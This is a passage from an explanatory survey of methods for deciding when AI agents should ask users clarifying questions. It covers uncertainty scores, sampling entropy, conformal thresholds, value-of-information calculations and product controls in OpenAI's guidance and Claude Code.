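A low confidence score doesn't show whether a question would help. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because hundreds of shirts match the request, or because the user never gave a size. The user can supply the size, but asking them to search through the shirts defeats the purpose of having an agent.

Matsnev therefore had agents write two numbers. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to make progress, given how it understands the task. Request uncertainty measures how incomplete the request is. It is 0 if there is exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent writes its request uncertainty before choosing an action, and must ask a clarifying question if it is at least 0.5.

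*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, similarly separates what the user wants from what the model predicts, but calculates uncertainty over the agent's tool parameters. For instance, if the recipient field of an e-mail tool could be either finance or product, the agent could ask about that field specifically.

To test the two numbers, Matsnev made half of a set of online shopping and household tasks incomplete, for example by removing a color or changing an instruction to "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the original instruction. The table gives averages over five models, with up to 100 tasks for each. F1 combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, but here precision is the share of tasks the agent asked about that were incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks it asked about.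 The last row gives calculated scores for an agent that asks on every task.

| Method | Household F1 | Household decisions correct | Shopping F1 | Shopping decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 39% | 58% | 18% | 32% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 68% | 68% | 46% | 49% |
| Always asking | 67% | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The separate number clearly helped, but the F1 scores overstate how well it worked. An agent that always asks has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives it an F1 of 67%, so the share of correct decisions is a fairer measure. Agents made the right choice about two times in three on the household tasks. On the shopping tasks they did no better than chance, although one model, GLM-4.7, was right 72% of the time.

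Changing the threshold also affected models differently. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked on 62% of the incomplete tasks at a threshold of 0.25 but only 4% at 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked on 98% of them at both thresholds, though it asked on far fewer complete tasks at the higher one. A developer therefore can't reuse one model's threshold with another. The agents could see the threshold in their instructions, so a model may have first decided whether to ask and then picked an estimate to match.

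Producing the extra numbers may distract the agent from its task. Average success fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with both numbers and a record of past ones. With roughly 2,500 runs per method, a drop that small could be chance. Success fell much more on some of the harder tasks, such as those on simulated websites, where it went from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev read runs that failed only with the extra number and found that the agents debated at length whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to what to do next. A separate model call avoids this problem but costs more.

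### Disagreement between attempts

A developer can also measure doubt without asking the model to describe it, by running the model several times on the same instruction and checking whether it does the same thing. Attempts that differ only in wording should count as the same, so that "send it to finance" and "e-mail the finance team" don't look like a disagreement. If a share pᵢ of the attempts follows interpretation i, the entropy of the attempts is

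H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all the attempts agree and grows as they spread over more interpretations. Suppose an agent drafts ten plans for sending the report. If it picks finance in nine and product in one, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it picks finance in six and product in four, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. An agent with a threshold of 0.7 bits would ask only in the second case.

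Cases with similar entropy can have different chances of error, though. Suppose there were a third team, and finance appeared in eight plans and the other two teams in one each. The entropy would be 0.92 bits, almost as high as in the six-to-four case, but if the shares are accurate, finance would be wrong only 20% of the time instead of 40%. People may find a setting easier to understand if it uses the share of attempts that disagree with the most common choice.

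The shares may also be inaccurate. A model that always assumes "the team" means finance will choose finance in all ten attempts, however many teams the user has. This method therefore misses the confident wrong assumptions that cause silent guesses. It also requires many model calls, since ten attempts at each of 50 steps adds up to 500.

ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs and asks the user a question if the outputs differ. In the later paper *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a bug in one of the programs also makes the outputs differ, so the user gets questions about requests that were already clear.

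Their own method, CONTRA, tests individual questions instead. It works as follows:

1. A model lists many possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behavior, and those that the request already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
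4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, dropping any that an earlier answer has made unnecessary.

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts customers by name. The agent would keep a question about whether to ignore capital letters, because the answer changes the program's output, but discard one about what to call a variable.

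Fang and colleagues compared four methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. The benchmark lists the questions an agent should ask for each incomplete task. Precision and recall compare the agent's questions with that list. The figures are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
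|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the agent to ask or write code | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Separate intent agent | 33% | 24% | 27% |
| Disagreement between programs (ClarifyGPT) | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| Testing each question (CONTRA) | 45% | 38% | 41% |

The separate intent agent from *Ask or Assume?* helped much less here than in the original experiment. It found slightly more of the listed questions but also asked more unnecessary ones. The two results are compatible because the original experiment counted bugs fixed in large projects, while this one compared questions with a list, and an agent can fix a bug without asking everything on such a list. Still, the newer result makes it unwise to assume that adding a second agent will close most of the gap elsewhere.

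CONTRA was the best of the four with every model, but it still missed more than 60% of the listed questions. Checking whether the request already contained the answer was especially useful. Without that check, precision with GPT-5-mini fell from 36% to 26%. Running the programs was more of a trade-off, since removing that step lowered precision to 28% but raised recall from 35% to 39%. An eagerness setting could require a difference in behavior when the user wants few questions and drop that requirement when they want more.

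The method suits code because a computer can run six versions of a program and discard them. An agent can't test its options by e-mailing a report to both teams, but it could compare draft plans and ask only if they lead to different actions.

### Turning a target success rate into a threshold

A user can't tell from a threshold of 0.7 bits how often the agent will be wrong. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had users choose a success rate instead. Their system, KnowNo, set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

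Suppose a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, and someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. A language model lists four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the system adds E for "an option not listed here". The model is then prompted to choose a letter, and each option's score is the probability the model gives its letter. The system scores letters rather than sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

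The system needs calibration data: past situations in which people have marked the right option. For each one, it subtracts the probability the model gave the right option from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. It sorts the N scores from lowest to highest. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, it takes the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and calls it q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

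With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th result. If that is 0.70, the cut-off is 30%. An agent that gives finance 60% and product 40% keeps both options and asks. If it gives them 75% and 25%, it keeps only finance and sends the report. If the user raises the target to 95%, q becomes the 95th result. If that is 0.80, the cut-off falls to 20%, and the agent also asks in the second case. The target therefore lets users set how readily the agent asks, in units they can understand.

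The guarantee comes from ranking the results. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old result. If it is no higher, the right option survives the cut-off. The robot then either carries out that option or offers it to a person, and the guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but then more options survive and the robot asks more often. In simulated and real robot tasks, KnowNo achieved the target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

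The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Tasks with several steps break this requirement, because what a robot does at one step affects what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one case and scored it by the step where the right option got its lowest probability. This restores the guarantee for new tasks of the same kind, but longer tasks need a higher success rate at each step. If the steps were independent, a 90% chance of getting through 20 of them would require about 99.5% on each. Reaching that rate requires a lower cut-off, which makes the agent ask more often.

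The assumption is even less likely to hold for open-ended agent work. An office agent gets different requests from different users, and past requests may not resemble current ones. A new version of the model changes the scores, so the developer has to calibrate again. Someone also has to mark the acceptable options at each step of the calibration tasks, which is manageable for moving bowls but much harder for a coding task with hundreds of actions. Even when the assumption holds, the target is only an average across requests. If 80% of requests are routine, an agent can reach 90% by getting all of those right and half of the unusual ones wrong.

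More recent methods for software and web agents don't attach a success rate to the threshold. Matsnev uses a default cut-off of 0.5, and CONTRA replaces the cut-off with a test of whether the answer to a question would change anything. *UA-ChatDev* keeps a calibration step, but uses it to decide when to look something up. Calibration is worth keeping even where the guarantee doesn't hold. Developers can check recent tasks to see how often the agent's guesses were wrong at each confidence level, and repeat the check whenever the model or the users change.

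A target success rate also counts all failures equally. Sending salaries to the wrong team counts the same as sending a lunch menu to the wrong team, although most users would want the agent to ask a question only before sending the salaries.

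## Calculating whether a question is worth its cost

The value of information is how much an agent can expect the outcome to improve if it gets an answer before acting. For example, an answer that stops the agent from sending salaries to the wrong team is worth more than one that stops it from sending them a lunch menu. The agent can compare this value with the question cost, which is the time, effort and delay that one question imposes on the user, and ask only if the value is higher.

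### The rule

The agent needs a list of possible interpretations of the instruction, a probability for each, and a score for how well each possible action would turn out under each interpretation. If it doesn't ask, its best option is the action with the highest average score, weighting each interpretation by its probability. V(now) is that highest average.

To value a question, the agent considers each answer that the user might give. For each one, it updates the probabilities, picks the action that would then be best and notes its average score. V(after) is the average of those scores, weighting each by how likely the answer is. The agent should ask if

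V(after) − V(now) > c

where c is the question cost in the same units as the scores. If it has several questions in mind, it asks the one with the largest difference, then repeats the calculation using the answer.

The rule is older than language models. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961, and Ronald Howard published "Information Value Theory" in 1966. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision whether to ask a question mid-task as a special case of the same problem, and credits Rao and Daumé with using the theory to rank clarification questions in 2018.

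If questions cost nothing, an agent with accurate probabilities never does worse on average by asking. It can always ignore the answer and do what it had planned, so V(after) can't be lower than V(now). Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* for an agent that has the same actions available before and after the answer.

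An answer is worth something only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two teams the user meant, but plans to save the report in a folder that both teams use. Asking is pointless because the agent would use the same folder either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, similarly notes that a question has no positive information value if its answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions. CONTRA's test of whether an answer would change a program's output is a yes-or-no version of this rule.

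### The threshold for two readings

Suppose again that the agent has to choose between finance and product. Let p be its confidence in the likelier team, and L the loss from choosing the wrong team instead of the right one. Score the right choice as 0 and the wrong one as −L. If the agent acts now, its average score is −(1 − p)L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, its score is 0. The answer is therefore worth (1 − p)L, and the agent should ask if (1 − p)L > c, which is the same as

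p < 1 − c/L

Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the user meant finance. If it sends the report, a mistake means the wrong people receive it, so let L = 5. If it only saves a draft for the user to check, a mistake means the user has to make a small correction, so let L = 1. The answer is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 before sending and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 before drafting.

| Question cost c | Sending (L = 5): asks below | At 70% confidence | Drafting (L = 1): asks below | At 70% confidence |
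|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | Asks | 90% | Asks |
| 0.5 | 90% | Asks | 50% | Drafts without asking |
| 2 | 60% | Sends without asking | Never asks | Drafts without asking |

No single confidence threshold can produce the middle row. A threshold of 80% would make the agent ask about the draft as well, and a threshold of 60% would make it send the report without asking. An eagerness setting should therefore change c and let the agent calculate a threshold for each action. The setting then reflects how much the user minds being interrupted, while the task determines the stakes.

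For many tasks, c and L can both be measured in minutes, though minutes are a poor measure of some harms, such as sending salaries to the wrong people. If a wrong draft takes the user 20 minutes to redo and a question takes 2 minutes to read and answer, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% confident. If the user is out and an answer would take an hour, waiting would take longer than redoing the draft, so the agent should carry on.

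A high c can also stop the agent from asking a question the user would have wanted. At c = 2, the agent sends the report with a 30% chance of choosing the wrong team. That's correct if L = 5 and c = 2 are the right values, but the user might have chosen c = 2 after getting too many questions about drafts, without thinking about what else it would affect. The value of L may be wrong too. If the report contains salaries and L should be 50, the answer is worth 15, and the agent should ask even at c = 2.

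Agents don't reliably make that adjustment themselves. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared system as when it would stay contained. In Tang and colleagues' framework, an agent can't take an action that lacks verified authorization, or one whose chance of causing severe harm is above a fixed limit, however large the expected benefit. With a limit of 5%, a 30% chance of exposing salaries would rule out sending the report, so the agent would have to ask or save a draft at any value of c.

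### Other options and imperfect answers

The threshold formula assumes that the agent will act on the more likely reading if it doesn't ask, but sometimes it has a better option. Suppose sending the report to both teams has a loss of 1, because one team gets an e-mail it didn't need. The agent's best action without asking now loses 1 instead of 1.5, so the answer is worth only 1.

The formula also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the user meant the product team, but the report contains financial details. Sending it to product by mistake has a loss of 10, and sending it to finance by mistake has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 3 from sending it to product and 0.7 from sending it to finance. If the agent can't ask, it should send the report to finance, even though it would choose product if it considered only its confidence.

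Users' replies don't always settle the question, either. If there's a 20% chance that the user replies "whatever you think", a question whose answer would be worth 1.5 is worth 1.2 on average.

The same calculation applies to looking something up, which costs tokens and time instead of the user's attention. Suppose a question costs 0.5, while a search costs 0.1 and has an 80% chance of finding which team the user meant. If the agent asks straight away before sending the report, the net benefit is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. If it searches first and asks only when the search finds nothing, the net benefit is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.3. Searching first is better here, but it wouldn't be if the search were very unlikely to succeed, for example because the user never wrote the preference down.

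The cost of a question can also depend on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. When an agent searches for an answer on one task instead of asking, that person is free to help with the others. A user with ten agents running may therefore need a higher c than a user with one, even if each question takes the same time to answer.

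### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied expected utility to the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. His system, LookOut, read each e-mail that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then wait, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

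Horvitz scored each outcome from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores are:

| LookOut's choice | The user wants to schedule | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in an appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants to schedule is P, acting has an average score of P, asking has 0.7 + 0.2P, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.8P. Doing nothing is best when P is below 30%, asking is best between 30% and 87.5%, and acting is best above 87.5%. If an unwanted appointment were less annoying, with a score of 0.4 instead of 0, LookOut should act when P is above 75%.

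These scores depend on the situation. Horvitz noted that unwanted help is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be the best policy only if the benefit of intervening rises steadily with the probability and everything else about the action stays the same.

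LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly or enter their own scores, from which the program calculated the thresholds. This gave it an eagerness setting long before agents ran on language models. Setting thresholds directly was reasonable for a program that offered one service and could make only a few kinds of mistake. An agent that can e-mail salaries or rename a draft would need a separate pair of thresholds for every kind of action.

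### Estimating the value with a language model

LookOut had a classifier for one question about the user's goals. A general agent has to estimate the probabilities and scores for whatever task it gets. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this without further training. Their agent works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing that the user might want.
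2. It considers a few questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which keeps the number of possible answers small.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is. It then adds the imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
4. It calculates how much each question would improve the expected outcome and subtracts c.
5. If the best result is positive, it asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

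Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a guessing game, the agent earned 1 point for identifying the correct animal out of 100. In medical diagnosis, it earned 10 points for identifying the correct disease out of 15, using real conversations between doctors and patients. In the flight task, it saw five of a user's earlier choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In online shopping, it had to buy the right product after the researchers removed details such as size and color from the request.

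They compared the rule with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This was a demanding comparison because they picked the best number of questions or threshold for each task and cost afterwards, and a developer wouldn't know those values in advance.

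In one pair of runs with the same question cost, 0.05, the stakes affected how many questions the agent using the rule asked. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident in the right answer, an alpaca. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The agent using the rule valued another question at 0.70, continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. Dong and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often the rule makes such a difference.

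When the agent was 55% confident with 1 point at stake, an answer that identified the animal would have been worth 0.45 points. The agent valued its next question at only 0.05 points, because one yes-or-no answer would have left many animals possible.

The rule did worse on shopping, the task most like ordinary agent work. At a cost of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the rule and 0.54 when it never asked. With Gemini, the rule tied with the best alternative at a cost of 0.01, but at 0.05 it scored 0.50, against 0.51 for a confidence threshold. The count of 18 out of 20 presumably treats small losses as matches, since GPT-4.1 also did slightly better without the rule on the games at the lowest cost, when it always asked up to 20 questions.

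The rule's clear losses came when the cost of a question was high. On the animal and medical tasks combined, Gemini scored 1.38 with the rule at a cost of 0.10, against 2.28 with a confidence threshold. At a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96 with the rule, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. Gemini must have overestimated what the answers were worth. This is a problem for an eagerness setting, since a user who chooses a high c is trying to avoid questions with low-value answers.

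Raising c did usually reduce the number of questions. The table shows the average per task for agents using the rule.

| Task | GPT-4.1, c = 0.01 | GPT-4.1, c = 0.05 | Gemini, c = 0.01 | Gemini, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal game | 11.8 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Medical diagnosis | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Flights | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Shopping | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The small change in medical diagnosis makes sense, because 0.05 is still small compared with 10 points. The animal game results are harder to explain, because the same increase in c halved the number of questions Gemini asked but barely changed the number GPT-4.1 asked. A developer therefore can't assume that a given c will produce the same behavior in two models.

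### Errors in the probabilities

All of these calculations depend on the model's own probability estimates. Dong and colleagues checked whether the option the model rated most likely was right as often as its probability implied. The probabilities were reasonably accurate in the animal game and less accurate in medical diagnosis, where the stakes were higher.

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence before sending the report but is right only 60% of the time. With L = 5, it values the answer at 0.5 when the answer is worth 2, so at c = 1 it would send the report without asking. Such errors are likely, since Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence was well above its success rate on every set of tasks. But Gemini's losses at high costs came from asking too many questions, so a developer can't fix the problem just by lowering c for every model.

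The rule loses much of its advantage if it leaves out the stakes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested an adapted version that scored questions by how much they would reduce the agent's doubt. Agents using it chose less valuable questions than agents with a simple limit on how many they could ask.

Developers can check the estimates against what happens. If an agent repeatedly values answers at 1.5 and then does what it would have done without them, its estimates are probably too high. Checking for questions the agent should have asked is harder because it doesn't find out what the user would have answered.

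### Allowing for corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extended the rule to cases where the user can correct the agent after it acts. If a correction fully repairs the mistake, L is just the effort of making the correction. When correcting the agent is as easy as answering a question, the agent should act without asking, because asking would interrupt the user every time, while an agent that is 70% confident would need correcting only 30% of the time. This doesn't apply when a correction can't fully repair the mistake, as with an e-mail that someone has already read.

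REVOIR keeps five possible readings of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It generates five candidate questions, simulates the user's reply under each reading, and scores the agent's resulting response. It then compares the best question with acting immediately, accounting for the expected benefit and cost of a correction if the user can make one.

The user sets a word budget for reading the agent's messages and another for writing replies, instead of choosing a value for c. A message within the budget has a cost of 0. Above the budget, the cost rises with length and reaches 1, the maximum score for a response, at twice the budget. Most people would find it easier to choose a number of words than a value for c. However, the budget applies to each message separately, so a small budget doesn't penalize an agent for asking many short questions.

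The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous trivia questions with a simulated user. In one version of the test, the agent's first answer was final, while in the other the user could correct it. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. "Interruptions" includes both the agent's questions and the user's corrections.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Interruptions, corrections allowed | Score |
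|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the agent to ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Asking until doubt falls below a tuned threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budgets | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budgets | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

With the smallest budgets, REVOIR produced answers about as good as the prompted agent's with half as many interruptions. The largest budgets led to 3.6 more questions by the time the answer was final but improved the score by only 0.016, which most users wouldn't think was worth it. An agent that answered immediately scored 0.495, and one that already had the correct answer and reworded it scored 0.619, so none of the methods came close to recovering all the points lost to the vague wording.

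With the smallest budgets, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, averaging 1.0 instead of 1.9. With larger budgets, its total number of interruptions fell too. The other methods in the table interrupted the user more when corrections were possible.

The calculation uses many tokens. Even at its smallest budgets, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per trivia question, four times as many as the prompted agent. That may be acceptable before an agent sends a report but not at every step of a long task. This is one reason to train a model to respond to a stated cost, as a later section describes.

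Giving a model more time to think didn't have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a prompted agent using GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort. They suggest that the model spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer rather than on deciding whether it needed to ask.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided questions in a different way. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. Covering every reading takes few words when the answer is a list of four actors, and the scoring didn't penalize length. The strategy would work much less well for a long report or an action that the agent can't undo.

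### How far the best threshold varied between models

For each model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tuned a threshold for the agent's overall certainty, measured from 0 (all interpretations are equally likely) to 1 (the agent is certain). The agent asked questions until it passed the threshold.

| Model | Best threshold, answer final | Best threshold, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.65 |
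| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.45 |

With only two readings, 0.85 would correspond to about 98% confidence in the more likely one, and 0.25 to about 79%. The experiment used five readings, so the match isn't exact, but a developer who moved a threshold from one of these models to another could easily get far too many questions or far too few.

Allowing corrections should lower the best threshold, because a wrong answer becomes less serious. It did for two of the models, but for Llama-3.1-70B the best threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.85. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since the researchers tuned the thresholds on only 380 examples and several values may have worked almost equally well. Even so, changing what the user can correct could require a new threshold, just as changing the model does.

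A question cost is easier to interpret than a threshold. Two minutes of a user's time means the same thing for any model, and if the agent asks too often at that cost, the developer knows that its estimates are wrong. If an agent with a threshold of 0.65 asks too often, the developer can't easily tell whether the agent is misjudging its uncertainty or the threshold was poorly chosen.

### Several preferences and several gaps

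REVOIR did especially well on simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Running on Llama-3.1-70B with example users in its prompt, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of users who weren't in those examples. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The cost of a question was set at only 0.0005, so REVOIR held back mainly when it estimated that an answer wouldn't improve the plan. It asked all of its questions before it started cooking, so the results don't show how well it would handle gaps that appear during the work.

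These users were also simulated. In the trivia experiment, nine people judged whether they would have been satisfied with the agent's answers, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In most of the other cases, the simulated user had rejected an answer that a person would have accepted. Real users may therefore need fewer corrections than the experiment suggests, which would make acting without asking slightly more attractive.

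Both REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method look only one question ahead, so they can ask too few questions when an instruction has several gaps. Suppose the user requests a report without specifying the team or the month, each has two equally likely options, and the result is useless unless both are right. With L = 1, the agent has a 25% chance of success if it acts now. One answer raises this to 50%, a gain of 0.25, and two answers raise it to 100%, a total gain of 0.75. If each question costs 0.3, an agent that looks one question ahead won't ask, even though asking both would gain 0.75 at a total cost of 0.6.

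Tasks like those in HiL-Bench, which have three to five blockers each, are likely to cause this error. The agent can avoid it by calculating the value of several questions together before deciding that none is worth asking. It could then ask them in one message, which would probably take less of the user's attention than asking them separately.

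## Defining the levels of the setting

An agent can use a numerical penalty for each question it asks, but most users would struggle to choose the number. Products mostly let people write instructions or select a named mode instead. Some of these controls change how readily an agent asks what the user wants, while others change how long it searches or which actions need approval.

### OpenAI's written instructions

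Developers who build on OpenAI's models can use the prompt, the written instructions they send with a request, to adjust how readily a model asks questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives separate instructions for two things that could both be called eagerness. "Collaboration style" covers when the model asks questions, when it makes assumptions and how it handles risk. A "retrieval budget" is a rule for when the model should stop searching. In OpenAI's example, the model starts with one broad search and searches again only for specific reasons, such as a missing date or owner.

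It helps to set how much the agent asks separately from how much it searches, because a user who dislikes questions may want the agent to search more. For example, an agent that can't tell which team should get a report could search the user's sent mail before asking. If a developer discourages questions and also limits searching, the agent will have few options besides guessing.

Under OpenAI's sample instructions for a task-focused assistant, the assistant should ask only narrow questions, and only when going without the answer could substantially change the result or create a real risk. This rule considers the value of an answer but not the burden of asking for it, so the agent would ask the same questions whether the user was at their desk or in a meeting.

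Another sample, for a more expressive assistant, encourages it to ask good questions when a problem is "blurry" and to be decisive once it has enough context. The two samples work a bit like two levels of an eagerness setting, but they also differ in warmth and humor. A developer who chose the expressive version because it sounds friendlier might also get more questions. OpenAI's definitions separate how an assistant sounds from how it works, and an eagerness setting should do the same.

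The effect of any such instruction also depends on what the model does without it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. OpenAI suggests several instructions for developers who want fewer interruptions. One is to treat phrases such as "can you..." as requests to do the work. Another is to finish whatever the user has already authorized before asking anything, so that the user has something concrete to approve. For example, the agent would prepare a website completely and ask only before publishing it.

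That's good advice for permission prompts, but OpenAI's wording also applies it to clarifying questions. An agent that doesn't know which of two competitors to write about shouldn't finish a long briefing before it asks. Developers who use this instruction should probably limit it to permission prompts.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the reasons for stopping more explicitly. The table compares the three guides.

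| Model | Default behavior, according to OpenAI | When the suggested instructions have it ask | How they treat assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Efficient, direct and task-oriented | A missing detail could substantially change the result or create a real risk | Make reasonable ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | Asks more than earlier models | After finishing the authorized work, and before destructive or irreversible actions | Infer the user's intent from context |
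| GPT-6.2 Astra | May propose a step and wait if the intent is unclear | The scope changes significantly, the model is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the action is irreversible or destructive | Make reasonable, reversible ones and state them |

The most useful addition for GPT-6.2 is that assumptions have to be reversible and stated. An agent that followed this could assume which team a draft is for, as long as it said so, but it couldn't assume which team should get an e-mail, because it can't take the e-mail back.

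Telling an agent to stop for decisions the user has to make doesn't help much on its own, because the agent still has to work out which decisions those are. OpenAI advises developers to specify them. The operator of a travel-booking agent might list the destination and dates as the user's decisions but leave the seat to the agent. OpenAI also tells developers to be explicit about when coding agents running on GPT-5.5 should continue and when they should ask for help.

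The GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 guides include wording that makes a model proceed more often but none that makes it ask more often, so a developer who wants a cautious level has to write their own. Wording that led GPT-5.5 to ask the right number of questions may lead GPT-6 Astra to ask too many, so the description of each level should specify what the agent does as well as the wording that produces that behavior.

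### Claude Code's question tool

Claude Code has a tool for clarifying questions, called AskUserQuestion. Claude could already ask in ordinary text, but Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that answering those questions seemed to take users longer than it should. Anthropic first added a list of questions to the tool that Claude uses to present a plan. This confused Claude, because it had to present a plan while asking questions whose answers might conflict with it. Anthropic then had Claude write its questions in a special text format, but Claude sometimes added extra sentences or dropped options. A separate tool worked better. Claude can call it at any point, and the program shows the questions in a window and waits for the user to answer.

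Each call to Claude's question tool can contain one to four questions with two to four options each, according to Anthropic. Picking an option takes less effort than writing a reply, but Claude writes the options and may leave out the right one. If it offers finance and product but the user meant a third team, the user needs a way to type another answer. Developers who build their own applications on Claude have to add that choice themselves, while OpenClaw's question tool always includes it.

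A developer can also accidentally turn off these questions by giving Claude a restricted list of tools that leaves out AskUserQuestion. If the list includes only the tools for reading and searching files, for example, Claude can't use the question tool even if it is instructed to. Subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for part of a task, can't use it either, so a subagent that finds two possible mailing lists can't itself ask the user which to use.

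### How Claude Code's modes affect questions

Some of Claude Code's permission modes also affect clarifying questions. The table below covers interactive sessions and draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its documentation of the question tool and output styles.

| Mode or style | Permission prompts | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Before most edits, commands and network access | Available |
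| acceptEdits | Fewer, because file edits in the project run without approval | Available |
| Plan | Claude can't edit until the user approves a plan | Available and especially common |
| Auto | A second model reviews most risky actions instead of the user | Available, but Claude has instructions to ask less |
| dontAsk | Claude Code denies any action that would need a prompt | Claude Code blocks the question tool |
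| bypassPermissions | Almost none | Available |
| Proactive style | Unchanged | Fewer about routine decisions |

Auto mode affects clarifying questions as well as permission prompts, but it doesn't block the questions. According to Anthropic, Claude still asks if the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on questions. No permission mode answers AskUserQuestion for the user, so if Claude asks during an interactive session, the question reaches the user even in bypassPermissions, where almost every action runs without approval.

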